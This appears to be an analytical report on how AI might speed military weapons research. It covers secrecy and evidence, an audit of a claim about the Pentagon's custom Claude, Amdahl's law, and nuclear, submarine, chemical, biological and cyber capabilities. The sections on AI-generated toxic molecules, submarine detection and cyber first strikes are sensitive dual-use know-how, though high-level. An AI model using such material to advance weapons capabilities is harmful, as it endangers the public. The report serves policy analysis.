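Auditors can see records that the public can't, and they don't need the programme to look good. For example, GAO found that few of the W80-4 warhead's technologies were ready when development began, which NNSA had little reason to publicise. But audits are slow, agencies check them for secrets before publication, and auditors can examine only the programmes they know about.

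Leaked documents are valuable because nobody wrote them for the public. In January 2014 the Washington Post reported, based on documents Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA, that the agency was trying to build a quantum computer to break codes, as part of a $79.7 million research programme. The documents suggested that the NSA was no closer to success than civilian scientists, even though people imagine this kind of project to be decades ahead.

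Leaked remarks are less reliable, since anonymous officials have their own reasons for talking. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), one such official conceded that Anthropic's rivals "are just behind" in specialised government uses. The official was complaining about Anthropic at the time, which makes the concession more believable, but outsiders still can't check it.

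Official announcements are useful for names, dates and sums of money, but much less useful for judging quality. For example, the Department of War promises to make the United States the "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force" in its press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, but it is hard to think of a measurement that could show that it had failed. Court filings are usually more reliable, because false statements to a court carry penalties and the other side can object.

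### How much does silence count?

Suppose an analyst searches all these sources for a secret programme and finds nothing. The more likely such a programme would be to leave a trace, the more she should doubt that it exists. The numbers in this example are invented.

She starts with a 10% probability that the programme exists. Call its existence $S$ and her failure to find anything $N$. If there is no programme, she is certain to find nothing. A large programme, with thousands of staff and its own data centre, has a 20% chance of leaving no trace. Bayes' rule then gives

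$$P(S \mid N) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 1} = \frac{0.02}{0.92} \approx 0.02.$$

Now suppose that she was looking for a small programme, perhaps a dozen people adapting an existing model on computers they already have. It has a 90% chance of leaving no trace, so

$$P(S \mid N) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 1} = \frac{0.09}{0.99} \approx 0.09.$$

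If the same search finds nothing, the probability of a large programme falls from 10% to about 2%, but that of a small one falls only to about 9%. From a starting probability of 50%, they would fall to about 17% and 47% respectively. Finding nothing is therefore decent evidence against a secret model trained from scratch on the largest scale, but almost no evidence against a narrow model that a laboratory has trained on its own test records.

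The 20% assumes a competent search. If nobody has looked at the contracts or the satellite pictures, finding nothing was nearly certain whether or not the project exists, so the analyst has learned almost nothing. She also shouldn't count five sources that turned up nothing as five separate tests, because a government that can keep a project out of the budget will probably keep it out of the job advertisements too.

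The absence of papers that Flyorov noticed raised the probability of an American bomb programme, because that absence was likely if the Americans were building a bomb and very unlikely if they weren't.

### Auditing one claim: is the Pentagon's Claude generations ahead?

Around the start of March 2026, an anonymous Reddit user posted *Anthropic's Custom Claude Model For The Pentagon Is 1-2 Generations Ahead* on r/singularity. The post received about 1,800 points and 278 comments. Its main evidence was an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recorded on 27 February, hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anyone can compare the post with the transcript published by CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

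Amodei said that Anthropic was the first company to put its models on "the classified cloud" and the first to make "custom models for national security purposes". He didn't say that the custom models were newer or more capable than the public ones, and the interviewer didn't ask.

The post also quotes Amodei as saying that the models "revolutionized and radically accelerated" what the military can do, but this combines two separate statements. He said that the technology "can radically accelerate what our military can do", and then that commanders had told him, "This has revolutionized what we can do." The poster reversed their order, joined them and presented the possible acceleration as something that had already happened. When Amodei said that the computation going into models doubles every four months, he was talking about AI in general and explaining why it moves faster than older technologies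 such as aircraft.

The rest of the argument is inference:

| What the poster inferred | Grounds | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's model has the maximum computing power | It runs on separate, classified hardware | More hardware could give the same model longer to work on each answer, but wouldn't make it a later generation, and nobody has published how much there is |
| It trained on classified data | It runs on a classified network | In March 2026, models on such networks could reportedly read secret files but didn't learn from them |
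| It is ahead of public models | OpenAI had an unreleased mathematics model | A model that OpenAI kept for itself is no evidence of what Anthropic gave the Pentagon |
| It must have unprecedented abilities | The government threatened to use wartime industrial powers | A dispute over the terms of use explains the threat |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes that dispute. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses". Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", which is probably the best support for the post in the public record, but he added that the department had many other vendors to choose from. The judge found that the record supported an inference that the government was punishing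 Anthropic for criticising it in the press.

Officers had also told Amodei that losing Claude would set them back by six months, a year or more. That delay is another reason for the government to press hard, but their estimate was of how long a replacement would take, not how far the version they used was ahead of the public one.

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) lists four customisations: fewer refusals when handling classified material, better understanding of intelligence and defence documents, more skill in relevant languages, and better interpretation of cybersecurity data. The list doesn't mention a newer generation of model, which a company would normally advertise, though a secret contract could forbid that. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that government customers previously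 had Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku through Amazon. By the time Claude Gov replaced them, the public already had newer versions.

The strongest evidence against the post is an order in the Department of War's January strategy, issued seven weeks before the interview. The department said it "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and told its AI office to have the latest models running within 30 days of their public release. A department that was already a generation ahead would not need that target. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that, according to new suppliers, getting onto the secret networks used to take 18 months or longer and now takes less than three months. The January strategy has a classified annex, so it doesn't settle the matter completely.

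The poster was right that Anthropic had a much stronger model in-house, Mythos. But Republic World reports that when the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies in the spring, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had access to Mythos.

To confirm the claim, somebody would have to publish the version and delivery date of the Pentagon's model, or the scores of both models on the same tests. Sworn testimony from a person who had used both would also help. Anthropic knows what it delivered, but Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals court it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them. It also said the Pentagon can test models before deployment. Together, Anthropic and the Pentagon could settle the question, but neither has published the comparison.

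So the Pentagon did have a customised Claude, but the claim that it was one or two generations ahead is probably false. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon has since planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October 2026. She also mentions early use of "military-tuned" frontier models. That phrase could easily start the same rumour again, but tuning adjusts an existing model and doesn't produce a new generation.

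### Boasts and hidden failures

Few people who talk publicly about military AI benefit from making modest claims about it. Agencies want to secure budgets and deter rivals, and companies want customers. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded Ask Sage, a platform for using AI on restricted data, told German that the market for such infrastructure was worth "probably" $2 billion. The head of Arize AI, which sells software for testing AI systems, told German that he wouldn't deploy an AI without a product from Arize or one of its competitors. Both may be right, but they have a commercial interest in what they say, as does Amodei when he repeats praise from generals.

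Secrecy hides failures as well as successes. The Navy developed the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, as a secret programme in the 1980s. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled it in January 1991, after billions of dollars of spending and before any A-12 had flown, because nobody could tell him what it would cost to finish. From outside, a failing secret programme like the A-12 would look much the same as a successful one like the F-117 stealth aircraft, which people tend to think of when they wonder what a military is hiding.

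### What the Pentagon has to disclose, and its reasons for secrecy

A December 2020 executive order requires US federal agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI but exempts defence and national security systems. The military's inventories are secret. Toh and Ayoub cite a reported count of more than 800 AI projects in 2023, which covers only unclassified spending.

In a Brennan Center report, Toh and Ayoub argue that the Pentagon often keeps even basic facts from Congress and the public, such as what types of system it is adopting, whether they work safely and whether their use follows the laws of war. Suppliers also treat much of their technology as proprietary, so the Pentagon itself may lack the data it needs to monitor a system. Anthropic says the Pentagon can test its models, but a buyer can test a model's answers without learning what data it trained on. Toh and Ayoub add that the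 department has sharply cut back its testing of major weapons and its work on the risk to civilians. The Brennan Center campaigns for tighter oversight, and its report is mostly about surveillance, targeting and drones, so its criticisms apply less directly to research. But the AI office's stripped-down website and the White House's unpublished testing framework fit the same pattern of withholding information.

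Some of this secrecy is sensible. Intelligence agencies give people only the secrets their jobs require. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gave German the example of an analyst working on Iraq, who doesn't need to read reports from secret sources in China. If an agency trained one model on all its files, that analyst might be able to ask it for the sources' names. Agencies therefore keep the files in separate libraries, and the model looks up only what the user has clearance to read. Describing those libraries and their weak points publicly would help an attacker. A Pentagon official told German that the department wanted AI at "all classification levels" but declined to discuss the schedule or the software design.

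These are good reasons to hide data, designs and known weaknesses, but much weaker reasons to hide how many systems have passed an independent test or roughly how much the department spends on AI. Congress could also receive details that the public can't.

### Could research disappear into a data centre?

Most of the traces described so far come from people and large facilities. The wartime bomb project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, built towns and drew many physicists out of universities. If AI did more of the research, a state could make the same discovery while recruiting fewer scientists and suppressing fewer papers. Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made inside a small data centre may be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside". They expect traditional warning signs to erode and new ones to appear, but they list as unresolved whether AI can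 make important discoveries this way.

How much outsiders can check depends on the kind of discovery. A code-breaking method could stay entirely inside a data centre, much as GCHQ kept public-key cryptography to itself. A weapon is harder to hide because somebody must make the materials, build the parts and test them, as the laboratories did when they dropped Aires Tide over Utah. AI could therefore help hide the early research and give outsiders less warning, but it couldn't keep a new missile hidden all the way to deployment.

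In the invented example, suppose AI let a large programme cut enough staff to raise its chance of leaving no trace from 20% to 50%. After a search that found nothing, the probability that the programme exists would then be about 5% instead of 2%. AI may also help the searchers. Pruet and colleagues think it could work out some technological secrets by itself, so results could become harder to keep secret even if the research is harder to detect.

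### A checklist

1. Find the original interview, contract or document, and read the sentences around the quotation.
2. Ask what "ahead" means: a newer model, fewer restrictions or better data.
3. Compare the date when the military could use the system with the date when the public could.
4. Work out whether the evidence is for a plan, a purchase, an installed system or a measured result.
5. Ask who gains if people believe the claim, and give more weight to admissions that hurt the speaker.
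6. Before counting silence as evidence, estimate how big the programme would have to be and check that somebody has looked for it.
7. Decide what finding would show the claim to be false. If its defenders could explain away any finding, the claim can't be tested.

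## How much could AI speed up weapons research, and toward which dangerous capabilities?

A laboratory that designs weapons ten times faster will not field them ten times faster, because design is only part of the work. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the same limit for parallel computers in 1967, and the formula now called Amdahl's law applies to any job with several steps.

### The slow steps set the limit

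Let $p$ be the share of the original time that goes on the steps AI speeds up, and let $s$ be how many times faster those steps become. The remaining share, $1-p$, takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop and design takes up 30% of that time. (All the shares in this example are invented.) If AI makes design ten times faster, the overall speedup is $S = 1/0.73 \approx 1.37$, and the programme takes 7.3 years. Design shrinks from three years to less than four months, but the rest of the work still takes seven years. Even if AI made design instant, the programme would take seven years.

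Now suppose that production takes another 40% of the time and becomes seven times faster. Each step has its own share and its own factor, so

$$S = \frac{1}{0.3 + 0.3/10 + 0.4/7} \approx 2.6,$$

and the programme takes 3.9 years.

| Step | Original time (years) | With faster design | With faster design and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Production | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
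| Testing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Finding and qualifying materials | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Certification | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 7.3 | 3.9 |

Testing, materials and certification took 30% of the time in the original programme, but they take more than 75% in the shorter one. Doubling the speed of design again would shorten the programme by less than two more months, while halving the time for testing would shorten it by nine.

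Amdahl's law assumes that steps happen in sequence and that the amount of work is fixed, but neither assumption quite holds for weapons. Engineers prepare for production before the design is final, and a change in one step can alter the others. DARPA hopes that AI can cut the number of test points in a flight campaign by a factor of ten. If testing time fell by as much, the total in the example would drop from 3.9 years to about 2.5. But a more novel design would give reviewers more to check, and if certification took twice as long, the total would instead rise to 4.9 years. A laboratory might also use the time it saved to compare more designs, which would improve the weapon without delivering it sooner.

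The same arithmetic applies to Aires Tide, which according to NNSA (2026) took a seventh of the usual time to develop. For a whole project to go seven times faster, the steps that didn't change must have taken no more than a seventh of the original time. That is plausible for a metal shell full of instruments, which didn't need plutonium parts, evidence that its explosives would still work after 30 years in storage, or the Nuclear Weapons Council's authorisation for full production. A warhead programme needs all three, so the factor of seven doesn't apply to one.

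Quicker test vehicles would still help a little. If making them took 5% of a ten-year warhead programme (another invented share), doing it seven times faster would save about five months. Williams thinks the Aires Tide method could bring the quick fielding of new weapons "far closer to reality", but he also says that no single fix is likely and that developing a thermonuclear warhead takes years.

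### Skills that nobody wrote down

Researchers spend some of the remaining time building tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who have studied weapons designers, as saying that written documents and computer files can't pass this knowledge on effectively.

Tacit knowledge matters in civilian physics too. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Western physicists who tried for years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire. They succeeded only in 1999, about 20 years after the Russians. According to an editorial in *Nature*, one detail they had been missing was how to grease a thread.

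In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons also depend on this kind of skill. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the weapons to some extent, even if it had all the documents. They thought a testing ban could also erode the skill. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) still counts the loss of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

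Some of the evidence comes from past efforts to copy the atomic bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers had Stalin's full support but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original project.

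The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody can say how much of the four years was due to missing skill. The country also had to produce plutonium in an economy that the war had wrecked. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a new nuclear state needs, and much of it is physical: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a place to test. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

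Established weapons laboratories have a different problem because few people can judge a new design. Designers at Los Alamos and Livermore told MacKenzie and Spinardi emphatically that their simulation programs didn't remove the need for human judgement. In 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling. A designer who was 30 at the last American nuclear test would be 64 in 2026. If an AI model produced a thousand warhead designs, reviewing them would become the slow step.

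Supporters of AI argue that it can help laboratories recover what earlier staff knew, and Los Alamos has a working tool for this. *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot on the laboratory's classified network that searches more than two million documents. Los Alamos calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue its eight decades of records. Language models now summarise the documents and pick out keywords, which weapons experts can check. Terrier answers questions about a weapon's design or production with passages from the documents rather than writing its own text, which makes its answers easier to verify. Los Alamos has published no test of how much time Terrier saves or how often it misses relevant documents.

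Laboratories can also record people before they leave. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that retired designers were returning to give videotaped interviews about details that blueprints didn't contain. AI could transcribe and index hours of old video that would otherwise be hard to use.

Williams goes furthest and suggests that AI can replace rare talent. He compares Aires Tide with Tallboy, a British bomb of the Second World War that he says depended on the genius of one engineer, Barnes Wallis. He says Aires Tide needed nobody like Wallis because its principal designer was a machine. But a cone that carries instruments is much easier to design than a bomb like Tallboy, and the people who refined and chose the final version worked at laboratories with decades of experience in similar shapes. 3D printing replaces some of a machinist's skill with settings in a file, but somebody still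 has to learn to run the printer, much as Iraq had to learn to operate the nuclear equipment it bought before 1991.

Fogbank, a classified material in some US warheads, is a case where documents weren't enough to recover a lost process. When NNSA needed to make it again in the 2000s, it had kept few records of the process, and nearly all the staff who knew it had retired or left, GAO reported in 2009. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the material they made didn't perform as it should. They eventually found that the original had relied on an impurity that modern cleaning was removing. The original workers had never known the impurity mattered, so no document in the archive could have explained the problem. Comparing old and new measurements with an AI model might have revealed the difference sooner, if the old measurements had been kept.

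AI probably helps weapons researchers most with knowledge that had been written down but was later forgotten. It helps much less with judgement and manual skill, and there is little published evidence that it can replace either.

### Does AI speed up science at all?

Amdahl's law takes the factor $s$ as given, and experts disagree about how large it is even for the research steps. Pruet and colleagues compare two opinions. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, which researchers would then keep for longer. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. This tenfold speed-up is a company's goal, and nobody has measured a similar one for a whole field.

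Those who expect little from AI also point out that science has become less productive per researcher as the number of papers has grown, so more output does not necessarily mean more progress. Those who expect a lot argue that AI can connect distant fields, recheck old results, and link hypothesis, experiment and analysis in one automated loop. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but concede that there are very few measurements.

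In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a much-cited paper by an economics student there, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper had reported that researchers at a large company discovered 44% more materials with AI.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 real tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. METR's newer data, published in 2026, suggested that AI saved time, but METR considered them unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The tools have improved a lot since the first trial, but the trial still shows that people are bad at judging how much time AI saves them, which is a reason to discount similar impressions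 from staff at weapons laboratories.

A January 2026 *Nature* study of some 41 million papers found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that AI-assisted research covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. Those who adopted AI may have been more productive to begin with. Still, the pattern fits Kapoor and Narayanan's worry that AI makes established lines of work more productive without opening new ones.

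In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, choosing experiments for an automated laboratory, had cut the cost of making a standard test protein by 40%. Both companies had products to promote, but cost is at least measurable. The experiments were quick and cheap, and a computer could score each one. Some weapons research is like that, such as screening nose cone shapes, but a great deal of it isn't, such as finding out how a glue behaves after 20 years in a warhead.

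The four areas that follow differ mostly in how much of the work resembles the nose cone and how much resembles the glue.

### New and tailored warheads

Critics fear that a state could design a nuclear warhead for one job, such as destroying a buried bunker with a small explosion, and field it within a few years. They consider such weapons destabilising because a leader might believe that using a small one would not start a full nuclear war. The country under attack could not tell a small warhead from a large one until it exploded. Williams argues instead that being able to field such "bespoke" weapons quickly would discourage rivals from developing novel ones.

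AI has made no publicly known contribution to the nuclear part of a warhead, and the United States has fielded a tailored warhead quickly without it. In February 2018 the Pentagon announced that it wanted a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, and by the end of 2019 the Navy had deployed the W76-2 at sea. The laboratories could work that fast because they modified an existing warhead. In that case the political decision mattered more than the speed of design.

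A new warhead design is harder. The US government wants to make 80 new plutonium cores a year by 2030, and NNSA has admitted that it will miss that date. The more serious obstacle is that records of past nuclear tests are only a weak check on whether an unfamiliar design would work. AI tools would make it easy to produce many such designs, and designers would be tempted to ask for a nuclear test of each one.

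The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* recounts that in the 1980s Livermore insisted nobody could be sure ageing weapons would work without continued testing. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer there and the only public dissenter, told Congress that the judgement of experienced designers, together with rebuilding weapons to proven designs, would be enough. The United States has broadly relied on that approach since 1992. It would work poorly for a new warhead designed with AI, because the design would be unproven and most of the experienced designers would be gone.

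Better simulation could also reduce the pressure to test. If AI models helped researchers learn more from records of past tests, officials might be more confident in the existing stockpile. AI's net effect on that pressure probably depends on whether the laboratories use it to maintain old designs or to create new ones.

The current push for nuclear testing has other causes. In 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to test on an "equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time in many ways. Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, has since defended preparations for explosive tests by citing suspected secret tests in China, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control,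 Modernization*.

A state can weaken the seismic waves from an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The United States accuses China of doing this in June 2020. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests, as Thanh Niên's *Mỹ thử nghiệm nổ ngầm dưới lòng đất với mục đích gì?* reports, citing Reuters. The chemical explosion in Nevada in September 2026 imitated such a "decoupled" explosion, according to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. Scientists recorded it with seismic, infrasound, electromagnetic and other sensors, and will use the data to improve the algorithms that identify nuclear explosions. A state might use small hidden tests to check a new design without admitting it, and better detection would make that harder.

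The United States would also lose an advantage if it resumed nuclear tests. Experts cited in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would then test too and catch up on nuclear knowledge. Russia has said it would respond in proportion (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). American test records become more valuable if AI models can learn from them, and a new round of tests would let rivals start building their own.

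### Finding submarines

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are hard to find, so they would probably survive a surprise attack and could strike back. An enemy who knows this has little reason to attack first. Pruet and colleagues note that three NATO countries and Russia treat this as central to deterrence. A country whose submarines could be found might feel pressure in a crisis to fire their missiles before losing them.

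Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the science would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to keep its new Columbia-class submarines in service until the 2080s. Before the last of the twelve made its first deployment, sensing would already be about 50 years ahead of what planners expected by the end of the submarines' service.

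The example is an illustration, not a forecast, and the speedup it assumes would be very hard to achieve. By Amdahl's law, overall progress can become ten times faster only if the steps that AI doesn't speed up take less than a tenth of the current time. Undersea sensing needs sea trials, which depend on ships and weather that AI won't make ten times faster. If trials and construction account for half of the current time and everything else became ten times faster, overall progress would be 1.8 times faster, and a decade would bring 18 years of progress instead of 100. Even 18 years of progress in a decade could upset plans for a submarine meant to last four decades.

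AI's contribution so far is modest. Researchers have long used it to separate signals from noise in magnetic detection and to combine readings from different sensors. Generative AI shows some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but Pruet and colleagues write that "no breakthroughs have been confirmed". Such superconductors would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea.

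A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. At a distance $r$ well beyond the length of the submarine, the distortion $B$ shrinks with the cube of the distance:

$$B \propto \frac{1}{r^3}.$$

To detect a submarine ten times further away, a sensor must be a thousand times more sensitive. A navy using sensors with a range of 1 km would need at least 320,000 of them to cover a million square kilometres, a small part of the Atlantic. With a range of 10 km, it would need about 3,200. A thousandfold improvement in sensitivity would therefore make the project practical, though still expensive. However, more sensitive instruments also pick up more of the disturbance from waves, rocks and the upper atmosphere, so the gain depends on how well software can remove that noise. AI will probably matter most for this task.

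The attacker would also have to find every submarine at once. If the searches are independent and each has a chance $q$ of success, the chance of finding all $n$ submarines at sea is $q^n$. With $q = 0.9$ and eight submarines, that is 43%, and a single survivor could destroy many cities. Britain usually has only one on patrol, so the same technology would give an attacker a 90% chance of finding it. A sensing breakthrough would therefore threaten small nuclear forces long before it threatened the American one.

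### Biological and chemical agents

States have banned biological and chemical weapons by treaty, but people still fear that AI could help a secret programme find agents that are deadlier or that existing detectors and treatments don't cover. Such weapons would be destabilising because a government could deny having used them. Defensive research also involves much of the same work as offensive research, so an innocent programme can alarm neighbouring states, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could check whether a programme is defensive.

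In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had deliberately misused their own drug-discovery software for a conference on threats from new technology. In less than six hours the software listed some 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical warfare agents and others were new. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

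Their experiment showed that ideas for toxic molecules had become easy to generate. It didn't show that the new molecules would have worked, since their toxicity was only predicted, or that anyone could have made and stored them. States had developed lethal chemical weapons without AI for a century, so a shortage of candidate molecules wasn't what held them back. New molecules matter more for enforcing the ban on chemical weapons, because inspectors and customs officers rely partly on lists of known substances.

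The best evidence on laboratory skill comes from a randomised trial published in February 2026. In mid-2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks over several weeks. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the other group (about 7%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial is consistent with a small benefit. Models have improved since then, and there appears to be no comparable trial of 2026 models.

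The result is very weak evidence of how much AI would help a weapons laboratory. The novices struggled with practical steps that professionals do routinely. An expert team already has those skills, along with equipment, money and time, and might use AI for other tasks, such as choosing between approaches or analysing results. AI could be more useful to experts than to novices because of these other uses, or less useful because experts already know most of the information it would provide. No published trial has shown which is true.

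After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. This shows that a determined state could manage without AI, but also how much labour the work required. The editorial in Nature reports a suggestion by British researchers that the skills needed in biology have been getting easier to acquire, the opposite of the trend in nuclear weapons. If they are right, AI would add to an older trend. Producing an agent, keeping it stable and delivering it would still need physical work and tests that are difficult to do in secret.

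### Cyber weapons

A cyber weapon is a program that exploits a flaw in somebody else's software to spy, disrupt or destroy. The worst fear is that a state could use one to disable an enemy's communications, air defences or nuclear warning systems just before an attack. A state that suspected intruders in its warning system might misread a fault as the start of a war. These weapons are also hard to use as a deterrent, because an enemy that is shown one learns which flaw to repair.

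AI has achieved more in cybersecurity than in the other areas. Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic held back, is one sign of this. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a public competition, the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 a task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

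Amdahl's law explains much of the difference. Cyber weapons need no factory, alloy or plutonium, and a computer can often check immediately whether an attack on a test system has worked. If 95% of the work on a cyber weapon became ten times faster, the whole project would be almost seven times faster, whereas faster design alone would make the ten-year programme 1.37 times faster.

The remaining 5% can be difficult, though. Important military systems are often air-gapped, so an attacker has to get a person or a piece of equipment inside. The attacker also needs to know what the target runs, and foreign weapons may use rare hardware that no model has been trained on. The makers of Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reportedly tested it first on real centrifuges of the same type. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the same flaws, as the DARPA teams did,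 and they have the advantage of access to their own code. But militaries can take years to update old equipment, so attackers may gain more at first.

### A sudden "wonder weapon"

Some analysts worry that AI could cause a sudden jump in weapons capabilities, not just speed up familiar kinds of research. Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that often advises the US government, put this first among the problems he described to the Senate in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Mitre warned that AGI might produce a decisive "wonder weapon" and give a large advantage to whoever had it first.

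His example is a cyber capability so good at finding holes in enemy defences that it allows "a splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys all the enemy's weapons before they can be used. He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

The idea is least far-fetched for software, because a program needs no production line. Once one copy works, its owner can run a million, given enough chips. Pruet and colleagues distinguish a world in which AI improves gradually with more resources from one in which its abilities jump. They add a "spiky" case, in which AI is extraordinary in a few narrow fields, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere.

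But a first strike has to succeed almost everywhere, as with the submarines. Suppose it must disable 20 systems, and each attack has a 95% chance of working. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 work is about 36%. The attacker couldn't rehearse against the real systems without risking discovery, so it couldn't know the true odds. An enemy with nuclear weapons could retaliate with whatever survived.

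In Mitre's scenario, a company announces the model, so other governments would hear of it the same day and could start to protect themselves. The companies' leads over one another tend to last months, and a state would need to find targets, get access and plan an operation in that time. A government that got the model early and in secret would have more time.

The atomic bomb is the closest historical example of a wonder weapon. The United States was the only country to have it until 1949, but it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and its monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. The comparison with AI is inexact, since software might spread through a military faster than bombs did. Still, it suggests that being first with a powerful weapon can give a state much less control over its rivals than people expect.

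None of this rules out a wonder weapon, and Mitre claims only that AGI might produce one. His written testimony draws on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He advised the government to prepare for technological surprise, including a Chinese lead, and to look for possible routes to its own wonder weapon.

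## What can go wrong in a laboratory that depends on AI?

Every estimate of how much time AI saves depends on its answers being right and on the laboratory being able to keep using it. If either condition fails, the laboratory could lose the time it saved. A mistake in a nuclear warhead might also stay hidden for decades, because laboratories don't detonate warheads to test them.

### A surrogate outside its training data

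Engineers check a simulation in two ways. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. Engineers run it on problems with known exact answers, then shrink the time step and see whether the error falls as theory predicts. In the simplest scheme, which adds $\Delta t \, F(u_n)$ at each step, halving $\Delta t$ should roughly halve the error. If it doesn't, the program probably has a bug. Validation checks whether the equations describe the real object, so engineers compare the output with measurements. A program can pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, it accurately solves an equation that is wrong for plutonium.

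Engineers also have to check that a surrogate model matches the simulation it imitates. They usually train it on some of the simulation runs and test it on the others. But the test runs normally cover the same range of conditions as the training runs, so a good score is almost no evidence that the surrogate is accurate outside that range.

Suppose the slow simulation is just this textbook formula for the temperature, in kelvins, of air that comes to rest at the tip of a nose cone:

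$$T = 220\,(1 + 0.2M^2),$$

where $M$ is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound and 220 K is the temperature of the surrounding air. The laboratory runs it at Mach 2, 3 and 4 and gets 396, 616 and 924 K. The straight line with the smallest total squared error is

$$\hat{T} = 264M - 147.$$

Between Mach 2 and Mach 4, the line is off by at most about 5%. At Mach 6 it gives 1,437 K, while the formula gives 1,804 K. A common grade of Inconel, the type of alloy in Aires Tide, starts to melt at about 1,530 K. Engineers who trusted the line would therefore expect the tip to survive when it would probably melt.

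Between Mach 2 and Mach 4, a neural network would follow the curve much more closely than a line does. But far outside the training range, networks built from a very common kind of unit also continue in straight lines, so they can make the same sort of mistake.

Weather forecasting provides useful evidence because forecasts can be regularly checked against real weather. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained an AI weather model on data that excluded tropical cyclones above category 2, then gave it the conditions that preceded category 5 storms. The model predicted storms, but much weaker ones. It did better when the training data included strong storms from a different ocean, which suggests that a model can learn from similar cases but is unreliable on events stronger than any in its training data.

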